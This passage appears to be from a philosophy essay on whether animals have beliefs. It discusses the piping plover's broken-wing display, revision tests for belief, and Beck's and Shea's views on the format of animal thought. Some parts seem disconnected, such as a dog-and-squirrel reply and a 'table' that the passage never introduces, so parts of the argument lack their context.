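Starzak and Newen use the piping plover to show why learning from experience is not enough for belief. When a predator approaches its nest on foot, the bird pretends to have a broken wing and leads the predator away. Plovers treat people as predators, but they can learn that a particular person who has come close without attacking is harmless. On Buckner's theory, this might be evidence that the plover's internal state represents danger to the nest, since learning makes the state track real threats better. But the state still leads to only one response, the broken-wing display. Starzak and Newen conclude that it is not yet a belief, because it combines information about the predator with an instruction about what to do. A revision test should therefore check both whether an animal corrects a state and how many different things it does with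 the corrected state.

This reply is more convincing against Davidson than against Stich. Flexible behaviour is a good reason to think that the dog believes something, and it is hard to see why the dog would need to know that trees can burn in order to do so. But the behaviour doesn't show whether "squirrel" is the right word for what the dog has in mind.

In a 2013 paper, the philosopher Jacob Beck argued that we probably can't say precisely what animals think because their thoughts have a different format from our sentences. This explanation does not deny that animals have beliefs. A map can show every bend in a river precisely, but no sentence of reasonable length captures exactly what it shows. A monkey's sense of how many nuts are in a bucket may be more like the level of water in a glass than like a number word. Shea raises a related possibility, that the frog's state represents a single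 property for which our language has no exact word.

If this is right, we may be unable to choose between "fly" and "food" because neither word translates the animal's thought well. But some inexact translations are still better than others. If the bird in the table learned to leave beads alone, "fly" and "food" would both be closer than "speck" to what its state represented.
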